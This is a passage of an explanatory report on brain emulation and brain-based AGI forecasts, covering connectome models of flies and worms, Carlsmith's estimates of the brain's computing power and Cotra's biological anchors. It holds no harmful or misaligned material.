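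Work on the fruit fly shows how much labour a finished map has needed so far. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reported that a map of a female's brain and nerve cord appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) followed in September with the male equivalent, the largest finished map by number of neurons, which has over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections. RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) relays the team's estimate that proofreading took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron. At that pace, proofreading a mouse map would take more than 18,000 person-years, so the cheaper estimates depend on software doing nearly all of the checking.

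Nothing comparable exists for people. The human sample in the table contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which experts had fully proofread 104 by 2025. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of simulated time. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their team, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation shows that a computer can handle a network of that size, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone can copy a human brain.

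### The fruit fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

The claim that attracted most attention in 2026 concerned a fruit fly, and it relied on a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024. Their model covers the whole adult brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each cell is a point neuron of the "leaky integrate-and-fire" type. Between spikes, its voltage V follows a simple rule:

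τ dV/dt = V₀ − V + g

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, g is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. A connection's strength depends on the number of synapses in the map, and its sign depends on the sending neuron's transmitter, which software predicts from the images. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian account of the research, stresses how much of this is assumption. All model neurons share the same threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for each cell.

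Even so, the model made useful predictions. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as happens when a real fly tastes sugar. The model also predicted which neurons along this path could trigger the same response without sugar. Researchers tested such predictions by using light to activate the neurons in live flies, and most of the predictions were correct.

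On 7 March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video in which a virtual fly walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. The company attributed these behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" in its announcement, reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The next day its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

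Eon explained the system two days later, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It connects Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body that other researchers had built, and repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activates particular sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through the brain model.
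3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn left".
4. Controllers in the body carry out the instructions, which changes what the fly senses next.

The controllers could already produce walking because their developers had trained them to imitate real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements. Eon's system contains none of them. A few rules, such as "if there is dust, groom" and "if there is sugar, eat", could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. Eon acknowledged many of these limits in its own account. It called the visual activity on screen somewhat "decorative" because it barely affected behaviour, and said it had set some of the links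 between brain and body by hand.

Supporters of brain emulation were among the harshest critics. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in walking routines can turn badly timed signals into a normal step, hiding the brain model's errors. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might make it walk. In the same article, Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the system was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. But by that standard, Shiu's 2024 model was a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

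### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested the critics' suspicion with a deliberately absurd model in *The digital sphinx*, an eLife preprint. They modeled the worm's 302 neurons, fixed the connections according to its wiring map, and used this network to control a simulated fly. They randomly mixed the signals from 148 sensors, which measured the position and movement of the fly's body parts, and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. Activity then spread through the network to the worm's motor neurons.

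A separate artificial neural network converted the motor neurons' activity into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. The team trained only this network. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the network scores higher the more closely the model's legs follow recordings of real flies walking. After training, the model walked realistically, with natural joint angles and well-coordinated legs.

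Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. The worm network could not have contained the fly's method of walking, so the realism must have come largely from the converter and the recordings it learned to imitate. Lifelike behaviour is evidence that a brain model is faithful only if an unfaithful model would have been less likely to produce it. A system trained to walk like a fly may do so with a faithful brain model or an unfaithful one, so its walking is only weak evidence that the model is faithful.

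The peer reviewers of *The digital sphinx* accepted the warning but found gaps in the experiment. Brunton and colleagues suggested that a randomly connected network would have done as well, but did not test one. One reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the converter may have picked up a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and adapted it to legs. That would make the model more meaningful than the team claimed, though still not a copy of a fly. The same reviewer asked how anyone would have noticed the problem if the network had come from a fly and looked plausible.

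In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*) tested whether the behaviour depends on the wiring by scrambling it. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the female brain-and-cord map, kept the settings of Shiu's model and did not train the network. Fixed rules converted odours into sensory activity and leg-neuron activity into steps. Twenty simulated flies explored nine arenas containing 32 odour sources in total. With the real wiring, they reached 95% of the sources. When the team shuffled each neuron's partners but kept the number and type of its connections, the figure fell to 18%. When the team replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2%.

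These controls make the result much stronger evidence than Eon's video that the wiring itself matters, but they don't show that the model is a faithful copy. Of 15 pathways with a known role in real flies, only seven passed the team's tests outside the body. A model can apparently navigate well even with part of its steering backwards, since more activity on one side of the leg circuits turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

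Hobbyists have used the male fly map to play the video game Doom. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* explains that the programmers chose which neurons would move the player and fire the gun, so the game reveals little about how a fly controls its body.

### Learning and the missing details

In Shiu's model and in Eon's fly, the strength of every synapse is fixed. An experience changes only the voltages and the pattern of spikes, and the voltages leak away soon after the input stops. If the same odour arrives a day later, the network responds as it did before, whether food or a shock followed it the first time. Activity circulating in a loop can hold information for a while, but it does not leave the lasting change that people usually mean by learning.

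Modellers can add learning if they know the rule by which synapses change. Flies learn about odours in a region called the mushroom body, where Kenyon cells respond to particular odours. When dopamine arrives while these cells are firing, their connections to the region's output neurons weaken, which changes the fly's response to the odour. Minnick and colleagues added this rule, and their simulated fly learned to avoid an odour it had previously approached.

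In the network as mapped, each odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, so training the model on one odour weakened its response to another just as much. The team had to make one more correction, cutting the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength, before the model could tell the odours apart properly.

Decades of fly research had supplied both the rule and the target for that correction. Researchers have no equivalent for the human brain, because nobody knows all the rules by which its synapses change over hours and years. They also can't map every synapse in a brain before and after it learns, because mapping destroys the brain. Without these rules, a human emulation might respond sensibly for a short time, but it would not be AGI if the definition includes learning new skills.

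No one knows how much biological detail to include, either. Some details clearly matter for particular tasks. In a real fly's escape circuit, a neuron called the giant fibre excites a jump muscle's motor neuron partly through gap junctions, direct electrical connections that the map leaves out. In Minnick and colleagues' model, the signal didn't pass until they added those connections by hand. Other details seem to matter less. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections may differ between two worms of the same age, yet both worms crawl, feed and find mates.

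When a model fails, the cause could be missing chemistry, a wrong parameter or a poor link to the body, and when a model succeeds, other parts of it may be offsetting its errors. To find out which details matter, researchers would need a model accurate enough that they could remove one detail at a time and see what stops working. The worm is probably the best place to try, because its nervous system is small and takes little computing power to simulate, but nobody has such a model even for the worm.

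### What if AGI did require a copy?

If claim (a) from the first section is true, and no machine can be generally intelligent without reproducing a brain's neurons and connections, AGI would have to wait for something close to a working human emulation. Asimov Press says the first one is "likely in the next few decades", while Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the human brain remains out of reach. A date around mid-century would be optimistic but defensible, and a much later one would not be surprising.

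Mapping alone could take that long. The Wellcome plan for a mouse called for 20 electron microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has almost 3,000 times the volume, so the same method would need 10,000 microscopes for nearly 30 years. Expansion microscopy could shorten this considerably. Researchers could also give up on copying a particular person, combine data from several brains and let the model learn for itself. The project would then depend even more on the rules of learning, which are unknown.

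By 2026 some AI strategists were arguing that human emulation will come after AGI. They expect AGI within about twenty years, perhaps within five to ten, and emulation teams would need to test their methods on whole mouse brains before scanning a person. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the proofreading and modelling, people or robots would still have to slice, stain and photograph the tissue, so the strategists think a human emulation would take at least another year. Their argument is persuasive for anyone who already thinks AGI doesn't need a copied brain, but it can't refute claim (a), because its early dates for AGI assume the claim is false.

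More money could change the order. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and a map of a human brain at $120 billion to $300 billion would be affordable for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Money would speed up imaging more reliably than it would help researchers discover how synapses change during learning. The most valuable technical advance would be a tested way to predict a neuron's behaviour from a preserved brain, including how that behaviour changes with experience. Evidence that simple neuron models are good enough would also bring forward the expected date of brain emulation, while a discovery that individual proteins matter would push it back. Better AI would help with tracing, proofreading and fitting models, but it would also speed up the search for AGI designs that don't copy a brain.

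## How much computing does a brain do?

Brain cells don't add and multiply numbers as a chip does, so a brain's computing is better measured by how much arithmetic would be enough for a computer to do everything the brain can do. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives probably the most detailed public estimate. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, did the work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that this requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These probabilities are his own judgments, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

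Carlsmith thinks both figures would probably suffice, but neither is a minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying the only existing bridge across a river. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks could do the old bridge's job, but a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, it has no "equivalent" number of bricks, just as the brain has no single speed in FLOP/s.

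The condition about software matters because developers now create most AI software by training it, which takes far more computing than running the result. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. Carlsmith's figures cover only the computing needed to run the software.

He used four methods, which he called mechanistic, functional, limit and communication.

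### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's machinery in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith gives it the most weight. He reasons that a process inside a neuron affects what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

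Most of the estimate is a single multiplication:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The synapse estimate assumes roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The average firing rate is limited by the energy that spikes use. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex can sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Several older estimates used an average of more than 100 spikes per second, a rate that some neurons can reach.

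When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the next cell by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can represent that with one addition, which is 1 FLOP. The higher figure of 100 FLOP per spike leaves room for complications, such as the way the effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that process.

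The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one. Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for a factor of 10, the firing rate for another 10, and the FLOP per spike for 100. The FLOP per spike is also the hardest to estimate. Better microscopes and electrodes would improve the counts of synapses and spikes, but nobody can determine the FLOP per spike without knowing which details of a synapse matter for thinking.

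The calculation also assumes that the computer needs to update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, this requires at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even without allowing for complications.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but the computer may have to update each one many times between spikes. If every neuron were as simple as the units in artificial networks and were updated 100 times a second, the whole brain would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s. A compact model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ions flow through a neuron's membrane, take 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond,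 or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary for matching the brain's performance.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because researchers don't agree on how the brain learns. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning also takes no more than 100 FLOP per spike. Some of the changes involved are rare. For example, adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5% of the tiny spines on their dendrites, where many synapses sit, over two weeks. In artificial networks, backpropagation takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, so learning roughly doubles the total.

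He also expects the brain's other signals to add little to the computing needed. Neuropeptides, the chemicals that worm simulations leave out, spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells, and it may take several hundred spikes to release a single packet of them. Leaving them out could ruin a model's behaviour, even though including them would take little computing.

In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith explains why he finds the arguments for smaller numbers more convincing than those for larger ones. Neurons are noisy, so the brain may use many of them to represent a quantity that a computer could store once. In recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons, activity varies along only about ten independent dimensions. A program that tracked those dimensions might need far less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, but nobody has shown this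 would work for a whole brain.

### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, measures what the job costs them, and scales up. Hans Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its results to the rest of the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports whether there is an edge or some movement in one small patch of the scene. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and he allowed ten detections a second because people can't tell individual images apart much faster than that:

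10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

By his figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and estimated that the whole brain does 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

The retina estimate can also be scaled by the number of neurons or synapses instead of by mass. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give 10¹² to 10¹³, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, which would give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Moravec preferred mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the brain emulation roadmap, preferred to count neurons.

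Moravec also left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusting to enormous changes in brightness. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes an animal's retina sends out in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

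Those networks have to predict when particular cells fire, whereas Moravec's robots only have to find edges. Some of the extra arithmetic may represent functions that Moravec missed, and some may reproduce cell behavior that makes no difference to seeing. Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low.

Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image classifier, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and the classifier would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that speed. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's, and that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times more computing than the classifier uses. The result is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. He admits that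 he largely made up these percentages, and that it may not make sense to ask what fraction of the visual cortex's work a classifier does.

### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method uses physics to look for a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, a device that erases one bit of information must release at least this much energy into its surroundings:

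E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, which erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply could therefore perform about 10²¹ such FLOPs a second.

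This does not strictly prove that 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain. Landauer's principle limits only the erasure of bits, and a machine can compute without erasing any if it keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. If the brain computed this way, it could in theory do more computation than this limit allows.

Most of the experts who discussed the question with Carlsmith found this very unlikely, because such a machine would have to waste almost no energy, and neurons waste a lot. A single spike in the cortex releases more than 10¹⁰ times the Landauer minimum and signals to the next cell only that the neuron fired. This inefficiency is a better reason to trust the ceiling than Landauer's principle alone.

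The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that signals cross between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections in the brain each second. In a small sample of supercomputers, the group found about 1.7 billion such crossings per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, they would be comparable to machines with 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentions this estimate but did not check it. Its weak point is the assumption that brains do as much calculation per signal as supercomputers. If they do less, the estimate is too high.

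### How complicated is one neuron?

Research on single cells poses the greatest challenge to the lower estimates. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) describes an experiment by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They fed random signals into the synapses of a detailed computer model of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. Then they trained artificial networks of various sizes to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model neuron would fire.

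Accurately imitating the model neuron took a network with seven layers of 128 units each. According to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*, a network with a single hidden unit was enough for a simple integrate-and-fire neuron. Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so that nearby inputs reinforce one another. When the team removed the NMDA effect from the model neuron, one layer of 128 units could imitate it.

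Using an early version of the study, Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed its own network, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, twice the 10²¹ FLOP/s that he thinks the brain is unlikely to require.

Segev's group extended the work to human cells in 2026. PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* explains that the researchers used digital models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons. This time they kept the size of the imitating network fixed and measured how badly it did. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, give the formula for their score, the Functional Complexity Index:

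FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

AUC measures how well the network separates moments when the neuron fires from moments when it doesn't. An AUC of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.5 means guessing. A neuron with an AUC of 0.99 gets a score of 0.5, and one that is harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.9, gets a score of 1.

Human neurons scored higher than rat neurons. *What Makes Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons Functionally Complex*, an earlier version of the study, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to the number and behaviour of the NMDA receptors. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares one typical cell from each species and finds the human cell harder to imitate at every network depth. Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* quotes Segev's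 conclusion that a human neuron is "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device".

These results are good evidence that a neuron is not a simple switch, at least if the digital models are accurate, but much weaker evidence about how much useful computing it does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, whose path takes a supercomputer to predict, though nobody could use the hurricane to do a supercomputer's work. Similarly, the imitating network has to reproduce every quirk of the cell's response to random input, whether or not the quirk is useful to an animal.

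The size of the network also depends on researchers' choices. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a similar network with four layers, and notes that Beniaguev's networks had almost reached their best performance at that depth. The four-layer network still had 31 million adjustable numbers, compared with 9.2 million in the seven-layer one, mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond. Shorter time steps make the network bigger even though the neuron's computation is no more complex.

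The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron also depends on what the network has to predict. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed in 2003 that a two-layer network could imitate a pyramidal neuron, in a line of research that predicted average firing rates instead of individual spikes. If the brain mostly relies on average rates, as some neuroscientists think, the smaller network is closer to what a machine would need.

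Some of what dendrites do is clearly useful, but simulating it may not take much computing. Experiments suggest that a dendrite can compute "exclusive or", which means responding when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. A single classic artificial neuron cannot do this, but three of them can. In another example, from Carlsmith, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOPs if adding each input takes 1 FLOP and turning the sum into an output takes 10. If ten dendritic branches each process 100 of the inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. The increase would be much larger if the computer had to recalculate every branch each millisecond instead of waiting for spikes.

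Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If a neuron learned such a task, the case for 10²¹ FLOP/s would become much stronger. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could do this.

### The cost of an emulation, and today's hardware

An emulation must reproduce the brain's internal causes, which takes far more computing than matching its performance. A multi-compartment model repeats equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's in every segment of each neuron, so about 100 segments per neuron raise the total from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also arrived at 10¹⁹ in 2005, by allowing 1,000 calculations for each spike at a synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates rise with finer detail, up to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for tracking individual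 molecules.

Computer chips show why emulating a brain takes so much more computing than matching what it does. Suppose that someone who did not understand Nvidia's V100, a chip common in AI research in 2020, tried to estimate its computing power from its parts. The chip has 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, matching it would seem to take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times less. Most of the transistors' activity is a means of carrying out arithmetic that another machine could do directly. Someone emulating a brain without knowing which details of a neuron matter has to simulate all of them. If events inside dendrites turn out to be essential to what the brain computes, the computing needed to match a brain will be closer to the amount needed to emulate one.

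The table compares the estimates with Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022 with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. In the table, each of Moravec's calculations counts as one FLOP.

| Estimate for the whole brain | FLOP/s | H100 chips at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 0.001 to 1 |
| Mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 100 |
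| Image classifiers, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 300 |
| Communication method | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10 to 300 |
| Retina networks, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10 to 100,000 |
| Emulation with 100 segments per neuron | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 |
| Limit method | About 10²¹ | 1 million |

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, and companies have since built larger ones. At their theoretical peak speed, that many chips can do ten times the arithmetic that the detailed emulation needs, although a real simulation would reach only a fraction of that speed.

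Memory is a tighter limit. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, storing the strengths of its synapses would have taken about 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 100,000 of them hold 8,000 terabytes, which is still not enough. Each chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. An emulation that filled the memory with synapses and updated all of them every millisecond would run at about 1/24 of the brain's speed, even if the arithmetic took no time. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would avoid much of this reading.

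Memory could also be a problem for a machine that only had to match the brain's performance. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s assumes that memory is plentiful, so it does not show that one H100 could hold everything a person knows. If the software needed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would take up 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. It might need much less, since nobody knows how compactly a program could store the same knowledge.

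Even so, lack of computing power has probably not been the main obstacle to AGI for some time. In 2020, ten V100s, at about $10,000 each, could already perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but no one had software with a person's range of abilities to run on them. Anyone using these figures to predict when AGI will arrive would therefore also need to estimate the cost of creating the software.

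## What dates for AGI did brain-based forecasts give, and how have they fared?

Brain-based forecasts estimate how much computing a brain does and predict when people will be able to afford that much. The first well-known one gave 2010 and was wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the most detailed, gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2052, which many forecasters now think is too late. The errors found so far are mostly in assumptions about software and hardware. The biological figures are harder to check, because nobody will know how much computing AGI needs until someone builds it.

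### Moravec and Kurzweil

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec put the brain at about 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of the figure he later reached from the retina. He extended the trend in computer speed from previous decades and projected that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010, so he expected strong AI, an older name for AGI, at about that time. The imaginary Moravec in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* defends the date by saying that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift it by only seven years. The arithmetic is right if computers double in speed about once a year, because a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings.

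Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed by the date he forecast. Yudkowsky says this happened in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already more than three times as fast in 2002. AGI did not follow, and a low estimate of the brain's speed does not explain why. If Moravec had used 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure, his trend would have given a date of about 2017, which was also too early.

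Moravec's bigger mistake was to count only the computing needed to run a mind, leaving out training. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train. A computer doing 10¹³ operations a second would have needed more than 300 years to do that much computing. Yudkowsky makes a broader objection, that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the available computing.

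In 1999, Moravec changed his date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg used the same method and predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Those dates may turn out to be about right, but the method would deserve less credit than that suggests, because computers with the brain's estimated speed were affordable years earlier.

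### How Cotra's model works

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this by forecasting the cost of training. She announced her report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux". She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a single transformative model, whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. People often read her dates as dates for AGI, which is not quite the same thing.

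She first estimated how much training compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms, giving a probability distribution because she was very unsure. Then she forecast how much compute the largest project could buy in each later year, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the requirement. Her forecasting model's probability of transformative AI by 2040, for example, is the share of the distribution that falls within what the largest project could afford by then.

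For the requirement, Cotra used the brain as an existence proof. Some amount of computing had produced human intelligence, so a similar amount might be enough for a machine. She considered several ways of counting it:

- The lifetime anchor is the computing that one brain does from birth to the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor is the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history since the first neurons.
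- The neural-network anchors suppose a model that does about as much computing as a brain for each second of experience, and learns as current networks do. There are three of them, for short, medium and long training tasks.
- The genome anchor supposes the same amount of computing per second, but gives the model only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each training example lasts years.

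The neural-network anchors matter most, because Cotra gave them 65% of the weight. She measured experience in "subjective seconds". One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second, which for a language model is three or four words. She also needed to know how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse, which she called the effective horizon length. If the task is to predict the next word, the answer comes almost at once. If it is to run a research project, nobody may know for months. The training compute is then:

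FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains. With round numbers, such a model might use 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and learn from 10¹⁵ examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10³¹ FLOP. If each lasts a million seconds, or about 12 days, it takes 10³⁷ FLOP.

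Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. Some long tasks break down into short ones. Karnofsky's example is an essay, which a model can write by repeatedly adding a good next sentence, without training on whole essays. Several technical reviewers told Cotra that most important tasks would break down this way, in which case she had set the requirement too high.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm. Her total was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which works out at 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons first appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review that Scott Alexander published in February 2026, incorrectly gives the total as 10⁴⁵.

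The total covers only nervous systems, but a developer who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would also have to simulate an environment. One of Ege Erdil's estimates for simulating the whole Earth is 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Marius Hobbhahn, on the other hand, cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because he thought evolution was such an inefficient way to search.

The table gives the medians in Cotra's own report, with her assumptions about how quickly better algorithms would lower them.

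| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Requirement halves every | FLOP needed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

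According to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra gave 5% of the weight to the lifetime anchor, 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, and the last 10% to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes that the combined distribution gave real probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

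Cotra also forecast how much computing developers could afford. She expected spending on the largest training runs to grow rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a million-fold. The gap between what training might cost and what anyone could spend was very large. Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks lasting days to months would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

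The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model was probably too optimistic about the next few years, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other routes. In August 2022 she brought her median forward to 2040, which was an update to her personal view rather than a new result from the published model.

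### A lifetime of computing and the models of 2026

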